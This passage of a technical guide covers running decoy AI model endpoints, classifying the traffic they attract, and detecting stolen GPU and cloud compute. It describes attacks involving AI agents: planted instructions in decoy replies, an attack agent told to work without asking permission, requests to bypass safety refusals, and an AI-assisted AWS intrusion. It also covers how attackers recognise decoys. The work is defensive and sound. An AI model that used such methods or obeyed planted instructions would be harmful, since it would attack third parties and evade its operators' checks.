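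**Planted instructions.** Some decoys, including Honey-AI, hide instructions in their replies to see whether an AI agent obeys them. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with a published instruction that asked the agent to name its model. No agent gave its real name in 30 runs. In the 21 runs they analysed, every agent recognised the instruction as an attack, and 12 also called the server a trap. Asking for the model's name as a normal part of connecting worked in 14 of 15 runs. A decoy that needs information from an agent should therefore make the request look like a routine requirement.

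#### Attackers who know what to look for

Cordeiro and colleagues measured how much knowing the signs of a decoy helps an AI attacker. They tested three models with the same tools on the same eleven network layouts, with and without an explanation of the known signs in the prompt. The models correctly identified 19% of the decoys without the explanation and 97% (979 of 1,008) with it. The signs appeared about equally often in both cases, so the difference came from how the models interpreted them.

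The decoys in this experiment imitated login servers and industrial equipment. Nobody has published the same test for InferD or Ollure, but their code is public, so an attacker could write a similar guide to either. The informed models mistook a real server for a decoy only 0.7% of the time, though the experiment included just one kind of real server.

Owners can make such a guide less useful by changing everything that is the same in each copy of the software, especially the list of models, the stored answers, the error messages and the delays. They should keep their own versions private. An attacker who recognizes the decoy still triggers an alert, because he has to contact it before he can examine it. The owner loses the chance to observe the rest of the visit, and perhaps later visits if attackers share the address.

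### Legal and ethical limits

According to Hammouchi and Lenzini, security researchers usually consider a passive decoy acceptable if its operator doesn't attack anyone, tempt people into acts they wouldn't otherwise commit, or let the decoy pass attacks on to others. This ethical view doesn't settle what the law allows. Rules on recording communications, personal data and illegal content differ between countries, so an organisation should take legal advice before it opens a decoy to the internet. It may also need its host's permission, as when Elzer and colleagues asked their university before using its network.

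An owner who advertises a decoy as a free model would attract people who believe they have permission to use it. Someone else may also advertise it this way without the owner's knowledge. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that an attacker added to a service offering "free" models. The decoy received a real coding agent session, including its history and file contents. The person using the agent may not have known where the data was going.

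The logs may therefore contain the private data of people who did nothing wrong. The owner should limit who can read them, delete full prompts after a short period, and disguise network addresses before sharing the data, as Elzer and colleagues did. If a prompt contains a stranger's key, the owner shouldn't test it, because that would mean using someone else's credential without permission. It is safer to report the key to the company that issued it.

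The decoy's replies can also do harm. A coding agent may act on what the model tells it, so a reply containing a command could lead it to change files on a stranger's computer. Decoys should return only bland text and never ask the caller's software to use a tool, even when the caller is clearly an attacker. Some researchers have built decoys that take control of an attacker's machine, which Pasquini and colleagues consider a form of hacking back.

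## Reading the traffic that decoy endpoints attract

A decoy endpoint on the open internet starts receiving requests within hours, mostly from software that checks every address it can find. An owner who treats every request as an attack will soon stop reading the log. Only a few requests reveal what the caller wants, and to find them the owner has to distinguish between scanning, testing, free-riding and exploitation.

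### Sorting requests by what the caller wants

Scanning means checking what a server runs without using its model. The caller loads the front page, requests the software's version or requests the list of models. Ollama provides its version at /api/version and its model list at /api/tags, while servers that follow OpenAI's format list their models at /v1/models. Search engines for internet-connected machines, such as Shodan and Censys, scan in much the same way as thieves, so a scan reveals very little about the caller's intent.

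Testing means sending a prompt whose answer the caller already knows or doesn't need, such as "hi" or a simple sum, to find out whether a model replies, which model it is and how capable it is. These prompts serve the same purpose as a validation call with a stolen key.

Free-riding means sending a prompt because the caller wants the answer, such as code, a translation or the next step in an agent's task. These requests are often very long because coding agents resend the whole session each time.

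Exploitation means trying to make the server do something other than answer prompts, such as run a command, open a file, contact another machine or replace a model. Requests for secret files like .env also count, although many come from software that sends them to every web server it finds, not just those running AI models.

To sort a request, the owner can first look for code, a file path or an outside address where a model's name should be. Any of these points to exploitation. If there are none and the request has no prompt, it is probably a scan. If it has a prompt, the owner has to judge whether the answer would be useful to the caller.

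The owner should also read each caller's requests together, because one caller often moves from scanning to testing and then to something worse.

### Lists of models and simple sums

The Ollure decoys, which imitate Ollama without running a model, provide the most detailed published breakdown of this traffic. Elzer and colleagues ran four of them from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In 84 days the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

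| What the caller asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the models or the software | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| An answer to a prompt, or an embedding | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the prompts were tests. Sums alone made up 31,703 of them. Other callers asked the model to repeat a number, reverse a string of letters or name the capital of France, and 144 requests tested whether it could remember a word from earlier in the conversation. Callers asked for code in only 51 prompts. Elzer and colleagues give the example of a single line of Python that reverses a string, which looks like another test. In 19 prompts, callers asked for something harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

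Much of the exploitation was in the small group of requests to manage models. The 3,832 download requests came from 45 addresses. More than half of these requests named models that don't exist, apparently to see whether the server would accept the command. Another 501 asked for "abliterated" models, which have been altered so they no longer refuse requests. Some callers put a file path in place of the model's name, hoping to read cloud or login keys. Others tried to create models containing a cryptocurrency miner or a message asking for a Bitcoin donation.

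One caller on a Russian network tried a series of known Ollama flaws. The names of the models it tried to create contain what look like timestamps spanning only eight seconds, so a program almost certainly sent the requests. Some of the names also contain the words "probe" and "canary", which would suit a vulnerability scanner. It is unclear from the log whether a criminal or a researcher was running the program.

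The total number of requests is a poor measure of how many people were interested. The busiest address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all requests to the four decoys, while the typical address sent two or three to each decoy it contacted. About 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all of them, so an owner with one decoy will probably miss many addresses.

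InferD, which imitates 14 AI services on one server, received far less traffic. Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in eight weeks between May and July 2026. Of these, 64% were for the list of models or the front page. The clearest exploitation was the 601 requests carrying the credential harvester, about 2.5% of the total, all from three addresses.

InferD's callers were also less persistent. About 71% sent only one request, whereas Ollure's callers returned to the same decoy about 66% of the time. The choice of ports may explain much of this gap. Ollure listens only on port 11434, Ollama's default port, so its visitors are mostly looking for Ollama. InferD also listens on ports that ordinary websites use, so it receives traffic from scanners that aren't looking for AI services.

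A third set of decoys produced a similar mix of requests on a larger scale. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys run by Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection to AI providers. The decoys imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, and in four weeks from late October 2026 they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Scanning made up 76.5% of the requests. Another 7.5% were attempts to find secret files, and 6.4% were attempts to exploit software the decoys weren't imitating, such as WordPress.

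Only about 6% of Vectoral's callers asked a model to generate anything. On Ollure, 1,013 of the 2,793 addresses (36%) used Ollama's main function for answering prompts. Vectoral's decoys evidently attracted many general web scanners, which add to the number of callers but not to the number who want a model. A published percentage may therefore be a poor benchmark for a decoy that doesn't imitate the same software on the same ports.

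### What the test questions are for

Simple questions can identify a model surprisingly well. GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, found that requests from two IP addresses tried more than 73 model names on its Ollama decoys, starting on 28 December 2025. The requests used both OpenAI's and Google's formats and covered every major model family. The most common prompt was "hi", followed by a question about how many states the United States has. Some prompts also asked for the date and the model's name, and others asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which older models often got wrong.

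GreyNoise thinks the callers chose harmless questions to avoid setting off security alerts. It also concludes that they were professional criminals building a list of targets, because both addresses had long been used to exploit other software. That history is good evidence about the addresses, but the prompts alone could just as easily have come from a curious hobbyist.

The same question about states appeared in the logs of Didier Stevens, a handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks from volunteers' sensors. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) interprets it as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit. Bob Rudis, the researcher who caught the Bedrock thief, told IT Brew (2026) that a list of available models would be valuable to brokers who sell access.

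By late 2026, some callers had adapted their tests to detect decoys that return prewritten answers. The most common type of test prompt on Vectoral's decoys was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep all run away except, for example, 20, with the numbers changed each time. In other prompts, callers asked for the model's real name and told it not to repeat the one they had supplied.

Repetition can indicate that a caller has moved from testing a server to using it without paying. One client told Vectoral's decoys 6,408 times to multiply 17 by 19 and reply "ROUTER_OK 323". This was likely a program checking that the server still worked before sending it other people's requests, since the prompt contains the answer and so can't have been a test of arithmetic. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports a clearer example, where error messages showed that someone was using a decoy as a backup server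 for a live service.

### Why the totals in company reports can't be compared

Security companies publish large totals from their decoys, but they count different things.

| Source | Decoys | Period | What the total counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 4, imitating Ollama | 84 days, June to September 2026 | Requests | 290,887 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 1 server, 14 services | 8 weeks, May to July 2026 | Requests | 24,192 |
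| Lenhard | 14, imitating three programs | 4 weeks from late October 2026 | Requests | 426,832 |
| GreyNoise | Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | "Attack sessions" | 91,403 |
| Pillar Security | Ollama and other AI servers | December 2025 to January 2026 | "Attack sessions" | 35,000 |
| Zenity Labs | Ollama, LiteLLM and two others | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | Requests, by type | About 60,000 basic checks and 31,000 requests for model lists |
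| Wiz | LiteLLM, Flowise, Ollama and others | 90 days | Patterns of attack | None |

GreyNoise counts every session as an attack, including those from a campaign in which 62 addresses tried to make the decoys contact outside servers. It describes the people behind that campaign as "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters". Two addresses that were cataloguing models produced 80,469 of the 91,403 sessions recorded over four months, and did so in eleven days. Without them, the four-month total would be 10,934. A session is not the same as a request, since the five most common prompts alone occurred 88,570 times, which exceeds the number of sessions in the cataloguing campaign.

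It is unclear how many days Pillar Security's total covers. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. At that rate, 35,000 sessions take 36 days. But the post appeared on 28 January, so a count that began on 1 December could cover up to 59 days, for an average of about 590 a day. The decoys may have gone live shortly before Christmas, or the average may leave out quiet days.

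The 35,000 sessions don't measure the size of Operation Bizarre Bazaar either, because they include traffic from what Pillar considers a separate group. Pillar gave the operation's name to activity it linked to silver.inc, a marketplace selling discounted access to more than 30 model providers. The separate group was looking for the MCP servers that AI agents use for tools, and by late January it accounted for 60% of the traffic.

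GreyNoise and Pillar may also have recorded some of the same people. Pillar advises owners to block a range of 256 addresses that it associates with silver.inc. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses, which produced 30,514 sessions, falls within that range. Many customers can rent machines in one range, so the match doesn't prove that silver.inc was responsible for those sessions, but adding the two companies' totals may count one operation twice.

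Zenity Labs counts requests and sorts them by purpose, which makes its figures easier to interpret, but a few callers still dominate them. One address sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, and another sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models while trying 40 keys. Together they sent about 44,000 requests, which would be nearly three quarters of the 60,000 requests classed as basic checks if Zenity counted them all in that category.

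Zenity suspects a malicious campaign, partly because security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. The flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because a service may flag an address simply for scanning a lot, in which case the flag adds nothing to the decoy's own log.

Wiz describes attack methods but gives no total. Some intruders abused LiteLLM's connection test by sending a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then returned a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. Others tried to trick AI agents into looking up an internet address that the attackers were monitoring. A lookup would show the attackers that the agent had obeyed, even if its reply revealed nothing. These descriptions are more useful than a session count to an owner who wants to know what to look for.

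Dividing each total by the number of decoys and days doesn't make the studies comparable, because traffic also depends on where the decoys are hosted. The division gives about 1,090 requests a day for each Vectoral decoy, 870 for each Ollure decoy and 430 for InferD's server. But the simple version of Ollure received 156,169 requests in the cloud and 47,134 at the university, with the same software over the same 84 days. Server location alone could therefore explain a threefold difference between two published totals.

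### When the caller is a reseller's customer

The person who finds an open endpoint isn't always the one who uses it. Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain in which bots find exposed servers, machines linked to the silver.inc marketplace test them, and the marketplace sells access at 40 to 60% below the usual price. The tests came two to eight hours after public scans of the same servers. This delay suggests that silver.inc was working from scan results, but it is weak evidence of who ran the scans, since Shodan and Censys publish their results.

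A handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center set up a decoy that imitated Ollama and offered a few ordinary models. People then began connecting and asking for models that the decoy had never listed, according to *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (Ullrich, 2026). Ullrich, the handler's colleague, concludes that someone had found the endpoint and advertised it to customers as a better model, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Opus.

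One of these clients was a real coding agent. SANS ISC reports that its request included the session's history, output from the user's file system, the folders it was working in and a list of tools it could run on the user's computer. The decoy didn't call any of these tools. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) points out that a criminal in the same position could have used them to run commands there, unless the agent required approval first.

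The address in such a log entry belongs to the customer, or to a relay between the customer and the decoy. Blocking or reporting it won't affect the person who found the endpoint and advertised it.

When a request names a model that the decoy doesn't offer, its length helps to show why. A long working session suggests that somebody has advertised the endpoint under a false name, while a short message such as "Hi" is a test. The model name alone isn't enough to tell the two apart, because requests from GreyNoise's two addresses also named dozens of models.

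Ollure's logs may contain evidence of the same trade. Elzer and colleagues found 172 sets of standing instructions that told the model to pretend to be a stronger one, either kimi-k2.7-code or glm-5.2. A seller passing off a small model as a large one would need an instruction like this, though the logs aren't enough to confirm this purpose.

### Attack tools that borrow a stranger's model

Some free-riders want a model to run hacking tools. Zenity Labs caught three such operators on its decoys, and their requests differed in how close they came to an attack.

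On 20 March 2026, one caller sent an Ollama decoy a prompt of 140,000 characters containing the full instructions for Strix, an AI agent that looks for security flaws. The agent was to work for at least 2,000 steps without asking permission and keep its name out of its requests. Its target was a well-known French auction site. Repeated commands to retry followed, so a person may have been steering the agent. Zenity says its sensors blocked the attempt.

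The prompt also included a statement that the agent had full authorisation to test its targets. This is weak evidence of permission, because Zenity lists the statement among the phrases that identify Strix itself. A tester with a genuine contract would also have little reason to send a client's details through a stranger's server.

The day before, another caller had listed an Ollama decoy's models and then sent it 150 tools from HexStrike AI, a collection of hacking programs that an agent can operate, but named no target. A third used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to send 18 requests to a LiteLLM decoy. The requests contained instructions to bypass safety refusals and analyse websites' code, but the user's own messages were only greetings. Codex also sent details of its user's project, which led Zenity to a GitHub account that was probably his.

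In Ollure, Elzer and colleagues found no case of a caller using their decoys to attack anyone else, although some callers offered the model tools for reading and writing files. Much of the apparent conflict with Zenity's findings disappears if both studies count only attempted attacks on third parties. Zenity saw one, by the Strix operator, who was the only caller with a target. Its sensors recorded more than 1,400 addresses scanning and testing in roughly the same months. If one caller in 1,400 attempts such an attack, Ollure's 2,793 callers would produce two on average, and the chance of seeing none would still be about 14%.

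The decoys' answers may account for the rest. Zenity says that operators typically send a greeting first, then the full instructions only if the server responds. Half of the Ollure decoys gave every prompt the same answer, and the others could handle only common tests. Someone who needed a model that could plan an attack would probably have left before sending the full instructions.

Ollure's result is therefore poor evidence that such attacks are rare. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw another attacker use an exposed model to run an automated hacking tool. The ARTEX agents that sent their notes to Amazon's MadPot decoys that autumn were similarly free-riding.

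### Why nobody used InferD's planted keys

InferD recorded no use of its planted keys because Hammouchi and Lenzini hadn't put them where thieves would find them. hrbrmstr's sensors served credentials to anyone who requested the right file, and the machines in the Bedrock campaign collected 53 sets in six days.

Thieves do look for such files on AI decoys. Vectoral's decoys received requests for secrets and configuration files from 1,362 addresses. The SANS Internet Storm Center has seen scanners in a single campaign search for both MCP servers and the configuration files of AI coding assistants. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and reports that one attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its agent.

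Even if thieves had taken InferD's keys, InferD might have missed some uses of them, because it can recognise a key only when someone presents it to InferD.

An owner should record how many times callers have collected each planted key and how many times anyone has used it, because a lack of use is evidence about thieves only if they have taken the key. No uses after 53 thefts, for example, would suggest that thieves recognise the canaries or are waiting to use them.

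### A worked example with ten log lines

The log below is an invented example for a public decoy that imitates both Ollama and a LiteLLM gateway. Most of the requests are based on ones that real decoys recorded, and the IP addresses are from ranges reserved for examples.

```
 1  02:10:04  192.0.2.10     GET  /api/tags
 2  02:10:06  192.0.2.10     POST /api/generate
              prompt: "What is 7 multiplied by 8?"
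 3  02:44:51  192.0.2.61     GET  /.env
 4  03:02:11  198.51.100.4   POST /api/pull
              name: http://169.254.169.254/latest/meta-data/
 5  03:15:30  198.51.100.20  POST /api/pull
              name: nonexistent_model_probe
 6  04:20:09  198.51.100.77  POST /chat/completions   key: sk-1234
              prompt: asks for the model's name
 7  05:00:00  203.0.113.5    POST /v1/chat/completions
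              prompt: "ROUTER_OK" check, repeated every minute
 8  06:41:18  203.0.113.40   POST /api/chat   model: not offered here
              61 messages, 14 tools, a list of the user's files
 9  07:12:33  203.0.113.88   POST /api/chat
              150 tools, all from HexStrike AI
10  08:05:02  203.0.113.90   POST /v1/messages   key: planted key 17
              prompt: "hi"
```

In lines 1 and 2, the same caller scanned the decoy for models and then tested one of them two seconds later. This is routine on a public decoy and needs no action beyond keeping the record, but on a private network line 1 alone would deserve an investigation.

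Line 3 is a search for secrets, probably by software that tries every web server. The request matters more if the decoy returned a file containing a canary credential. The owner should then record which credential it was, to match a later alert to this visit.

Line 4 is an exploitation attempt. Many cloud machines get their credentials from the address in that line, and the caller is trying to make the server fetch them. The owner should check that the egress rule still works and that no real Ollama server is open to the same request.

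Line 5 is harder to classify. It uses a command that can change the server, but it names a model that doesn't exist, so it would do no damage even on a real server. The caller is probably checking whether the server accepts such commands from strangers. The next requests from that address will be more informative.

In line 6, a client tries LiteLLM's default master key. That key is public, so its use isn't evidence of theft. The owner should still make sure the organisation's real gateway rejects it.

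Line 7 repeats every minute, which suggests that somebody has added the decoy to a pool of servers and is free-riding or preparing to. A single occurrence would be a test. The decoy's owner can expect other people's prompts to follow the repeated requests.

Line 8 shows free-riding, probably by a reseller's customer who thinks they are using a different model. The request contains a stranger's private data, so the owner should restrict access to it.

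Line 9 is free-riding by someone preparing hacking tools. The owner should search the full request for the name of a target. If it names an organisation, the owner should warn them, because the caller can move to another open server within minutes.

The owner should deal with line 10 first, even though its prompt is the shortest in the log, because the caller has key 17, a canary that the owner planted somewhere else. The other eight callers needed only the decoy's address. The register of canaries will show where key 17 was stored, and the caller may also have the real keys stored beside it.

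## Detecting hijacked GPUs and cloud compute

Most callers who use a decoy endpoint want a model's answers, but the hardware that runs models is also worth stealing, because a thief can rent it out or use it to mine cryptocurrency or train a model. Each way of stealing compute leaves different traces, so an owner who watches for only one can easily miss the others.

A thief who sends prompts to the owner's model server uses software that is already running there, so the only trace may be extra requests in the server's log. A thief who runs his own code on a GPU machine leaves an unfamiliar program there, but the bill may not change, because a rented machine usually costs the same whether it is busy or idle. A thief with a cloud credential can start new GPU machines on the owner's account. The existing machines then look normal, and the evidence appears in the account's activity log and later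 on the bill.

| Theft | Decoy | What raises the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts to a model server | A fake model server inside the network | Any connection |
| Running code on a GPU machine | A fake cluster dashboard or notebook server | Any connection, and above all a submitted job |
| Starting new GPU machines | A canary identity with no permissions | Any call, including a refused request for a machine |

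### Matching the decoy to the theft

The fake model server can be one of the decoy endpoints described earlier, placed among the real servers on a private network and named like them. If a connection to it doesn't come from the owner's own network scanner, it probably comes from a machine the intruder already controls, so the owner can start investigating there. The decoy does not detect an intruder who reads the real server's address in a configuration file and never scans the network.

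To catch someone who wants to run code, the owner can set up a decoy that imitates Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across a group of machines, called a cluster. Users submit jobs through Ray's dashboard, a web page normally on port 8265. Each job contains a command, and a cluster without authentication runs it for anyone who can reach the page. The decoy needs a front page, a believable list of GPU machines and an address that accepts jobs. It records the command and returns a job number without running it. InferD doesn't imitate Ray, so the owner has to build this decoy.

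A safe decoy of this kind usually captures only the start of an attack. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers whose first job told the server to contact an address they were monitoring. The decoy will not make contact, so the attackers may never send their mining software. But they also read the error messages in Ray's job logs to correct their code, so the time-out error suggested earlier for decoy endpoints may prompt them to try again.

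A notebook server lets people write code in a web page and run it on the server. InferD includes a decoy that imitates Jupyter, a popular notebook program, on port 8888. Hammouchi and Lenzini designed it to record guessed access tokens, the files callers look for and any code they submit. Submitted code is the clearest sign that a caller wants to use the machine rather than just catalogue it.

To detect attempts to start new machines, defenders can create an AWS user with an explicit denial, as described earlier, and plant its credentials where a GPU credential would normally be, such as in a training script's settings. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* shows which calls to expect. In a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, thieves with stolen credentials looked up how many machines each account could start. They then requested machines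 with the "dry run" option, which makes AWS check the caller's permission without starting anything. If the credentials had belonged to a canary user, AWS would have refused and logged both calls.

The owner has little time to act on that alert. Miners were running within ten minutes of the thieves' first access, and CloudTrail's usual delay takes up about five of those minutes. The thieves created 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 and grow to as many as 999, for a starting total of 280 if the account's limits allow it.

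A canary identity can also be a role, which is an AWS identity that a user takes on temporarily. An intruder already in the account may try any role whose name suggests broad access, so a role called "admin" with no permissions and no legitimate users can catch someone who never found a planted key.

### Administrator rights in eight minutes

The intruder who moved through 19 AWS identities in November 2025 used both stolen models and stolen GPU machines in under two hours. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed the attack from the victim's CloudTrail log.

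The key from the public storage bucket gave the intruder read access to much of the account but only limited access to Bedrock. It also let him change the code of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on request. One of these functions ran with administrator rights. The intruder replaced its code with a script that created a new key for another user and returned the key in the function's output. He first targeted a user called adminGH, who turned out to have no administrator rights. A later attempt gave him a key for a real administrator, and 11 minutes in, he created his own administrator account, backdoor-admin.

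He first called a Bedrock model at 58 minutes, after checking that the account wasn't recording prompts. Over the next 53 minutes he made 13 calls to at least nine models. At 1 hour 42 minutes he began requesting GPU machines. He asked five times for a p5.48xlarge, one of Amazon's largest, but AWS had none free. He then started a p4d.24xlarge, which has eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, and shut it down five minutes later for unknown reasons. He lost access at 1 hour 51 minutes.

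The table shows which decoys he might have touched, assuming that CloudTrail takes five minutes to deliver each event.

| Time since theft (h:mm) | What the intruder did | Decoy that could have fired | Alert arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Took a key from the bucket | An AWS canary in the same bucket, if he tested it at once | 0:05 |
| 0:06 | Tried to take on the roles admin and Administrator | A decoy role with either name | 0:11 |
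| About 0:08 | Tried to create a key for adminGH | A decoy user with a similar name | About 0:13 |
| 0:58 | Called a Bedrock model | None | – |
| 1:05 to 1:35 | Searched secret managers and storage | A decoy secret, if he read it | 1:10 at the earliest |
| 1:42 | Started a GPU machine | None | – |

In *Defending against autonomous, AI agent exploits*, Desai (2026) argues that a decoy role would have stopped the attack at six minutes, before the intruder gained administrator rights. Desai works for Acalvio, which sells such decoys, and the argument doesn't account for the time an alert takes to arrive. Even with the average delay of two and a half minutes that Cox measured, the alert would have arrived just after the eight-minute mark. It would still have been useful, because a five-minute delay would have left the owner 47 minutes before the first model call.

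AWS logged the failed attempts on admin and Administrator anyway. The owner could have set an alert for failed attempts on any role, but employees also cause these when they mistype a role name or lack a permission. They are much less likely to trigger an alert on a decoy role.

The intruder's choice of adminGH suggests that a name alone can attract an attacker. He also tried to enter AWS accounts with numbers such as 123456789012, which Brucato and Clark take as a sign that an AI model was inventing them. Software that guesses this way is likely to try common names, so a decoy role may work better with an obvious name such as "admin" than with a carefully chosen one.

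No canary identity would have recorded the GPU launch, because the intruder used backdoor-admin, an identity he had created. By then the owner needed an alert on the real account. One of the intruder's scripts would also have opened a public Jupyter server on each new GPU machine, so that he could return after the owner revoked his AWS keys. A notebook server that nobody remembers setting up is therefore worth treating as a possible way back in.

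### ShadowRay's takeover of Ray clusters

Attackers often need no stolen credential to take over a Ray cluster, because Ray's developers meant it for closed networks and left access control to the operator. The security company Oligo reported the first campaign against exposed clusters in March 2024 and called it ShadowRay. In November 2025, Oligo's Lumelsky and Elbaz found different attackers using the same weakness. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, although some were honeypots.

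Once a server had responded to the test job, the attackers' code counted its processors and GPUs and requested 60% of them through Ray. It then used Ray's scheduler to run on every machine in the cluster. The attackers named their mining program dns-filter so that it looked like a system service, and encrypted its traffic on port 443, which secure websites normally use. They also took database passwords and, through one server, gained access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's code, models and data.

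A fake Ray dashboard exposed to the internet would have raised an alert when the attackers submitted their test job, before any mining began. Oligo gives no minute-by-minute timeline, so the time between the alert and the mining is unknown. Like other alerts from public decoys, this one would have been weak evidence about the owner's real systems.

A fake dashboard inside the private network would give stronger evidence but might never raise an alert, because the attackers spread through the scheduler, which sends work only to machines in the cluster, and used captured clusters to search the internet for more. Canary AWS credentials on a real cluster machine would have had a better chance of detecting them, since their code looked for AWS credentials. The canary would still have missed the attackers if they kept the credentials without testing them.

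Attackers have since exploited another Ray flaw. Anyscale (2026), which develops Ray, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026. Anyscale advises users to upgrade to version 2.52.0 or later and switch on token authentication. If an organisation has done this, its fake dashboard should require a token too. The owner then won't see the job an attacker tried to submit, but will still get an alert from the first request.

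### A gateway that mined cryptocurrency

In June 2026 someone mined cryptocurrency on an AWS server that had access to Bedrock, apparently without touching the models. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports that the server, named LiteLLM-Proxy, had a remote login port open to the whole internet. Many short connections, mostly from one address, suggested that somebody was guessing passwords. On 12 June the server downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an address that hosted the mining program XMRig. A few minutes later it began contacting a mining pool, which shares out mining work and rewards. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the server was later offline.

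Traffic to the mining pool exposed the intruder, and it isn't clear that any decoy would have triggered an alert. Darktrace had no logs from the machine itself and couldn't confirm how the intruder got in. A decoy login server nearby might have recorded the password guessing, but guessing is so common on the internet that the alert would have provided little information about this server. An AWS canary credential in the gateway's files would have worked only if the intruder had copied and tested it, and a fake model server only if the intruder had searched the network. An intruder who wants only processor time can skip both steps.

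The next day, a different identity in the same AWS account checked its email sending limit, then tried and failed to list and run Bedrock models. Darktrace found no proof of a link to the mining. If a thief had taken that identity's key from a file, they might have run the same tests on a canary key in that file.

Other intruders do look for keys before they mine. Microsoft (2026) investigated a LiteLLM gateway on which the attacker's code copied secrets from the environment variables of process 1 before preparing the machine for mining. Process 1 is the first program to start in a container and is often the gateway itself. An AWS canary would have been worth having there, but attackers who read only process 1 would miss one held by a separate do-nothing program, the arrangement suggested earlier for harvesters that read every process. To catch both kinds of attacker, the owner can put a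 second canary in the gateway's own variables, under names that contain a word such as "token" or "key" but that the gateway doesn't use.

### Tripwires on real accounts

A tripwire is an alert on a real account or machine for something that its legitimate users rarely do. It can catch an intruder who has avoided every decoy, including one who works from an administrator he created himself. These events make useful tripwires in an AWS account:

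- a request for a GPU machine in a region nobody uses, or of a type nobody has approved
- a dry-run request for a machine, if the organisation's own tools never make them
- acceptance of the terms for a Bedrock model that no project has asked for
- a new key for an existing administrator, or new code in a Lambda function that has administrator rights

On a gateway, the equivalent is a command shell or a download started by the gateway program. Microsoft's investigators saw both.

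These alerts are weaker evidence than alerts from a decoy because real users can also trigger them. An engineer may pick the wrong region from a menu, test a new type of GPU or move work during an outage. In *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes*, Groyz (2026) argues that most of the intruder's actions in November 2025 would have looked legitimate individually, because he had valid credentials and used AWS as designed. Groyz concludes that only the speed and order of the actions exposed him. Groyz's employer, Vectra AI, sells software that looks for such patterns, but the difficulty is real, and tripwires need the same kind of baseline as usage monitoring.

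A tripwire is more useful if it also blocks the action. Brucato and Clark recommend a service control policy that limits the types of machine an account can start. Even an administrator in a member account can't override such a policy, so it would have bound backdoor-admin. For accounts that never need GPUs, it can look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
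      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
          "ec2:InstanceType": ["p*", "g*", "trn*", "inf*"]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The four patterns cover Amazon's main families of GPU and AI machines. The owner then sets an alert for refused requests. Such policies don't apply to the organisation's management account or to the roles that AWS's own services use. One of those roles starts machines for auto scaling groups, and the November 2025 miners relied on these groups. If an account never uses them, the owner should also block their creation.

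### What load, power and billing data add

Billing data arrives late and helps mainly against a thief who starts new machines. The Sysdig intruder's GPU machine cost $32.77 an hour, so his five minutes cost about $2.73, far too little to trigger a spending alarm. If he had started 20 such machines and the billing data had reached the owner 12 hours later, the bill would have been about $7,900 by then. A miner running on a machine the owner already rents may add nothing to the bill, unless the machine is part of a cluster that adds machines automatically when it gets busy.

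GPU load can expose a miner on an existing machine, but only if the miner uses a lot of capacity or the machine is normally quiet. Suppose the daily load on a cluster of 100 GPUs follows a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An alarm set at 80% will go off by chance about once every 740 days. A hijacker who adds five percentage points of load raises that to about once every 160 days, and so will probably go undetected for months.

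Averaging over a longer period helps, because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of days. After 36 days, a five-point difference is three times the expected variation (10 ÷ √36 ≈ 1.7). By then the thief has used 4,320 GPU-hours, worth about $13,000 to $17,000 at the $3 to $4 an hour that Lumelsky and Elbaz give for an A100. The method also assumes that the owner's work stays the same throughout, which is unlikely in a growing AI project.

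The ShadowRay attackers' 60% limit served the same purpose, but it didn't always hide them well. On one cluster of more than a thousand machines, the miners used all the processor capacity on 60% of the machines. The average for the whole cluster could look like a busy day, but a chart of each machine would show hundreds at full capacity, so owners should look at machines separately.

Comparing two records of the same work often reveals more than GPU load alone. On a model server, the owner can compare the load with the number of tokens in the request log. If the GPUs are busy and the log is nearly empty, something other than the model is using them. On a cluster, the owner can compare the GPUs in use with the list of approved jobs. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a cluster where Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use although programs had filled 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Comparing load with the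 request log doesn't catch a thief who sends ordinary prompts to the real model, because his logged requests account for the load. The owner has to find him by checking who sent the requests.

Readings taken on a hijacked machine may also be false. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an attack that Elastic found in late October 2026. The intruders got in through an exposed part of Ray and replaced the software that monitoring tools use to read Nvidia GPUs. The altered version reported 0% load and random values for temperature (36 to 46°C) and power (100 to 200 watts).

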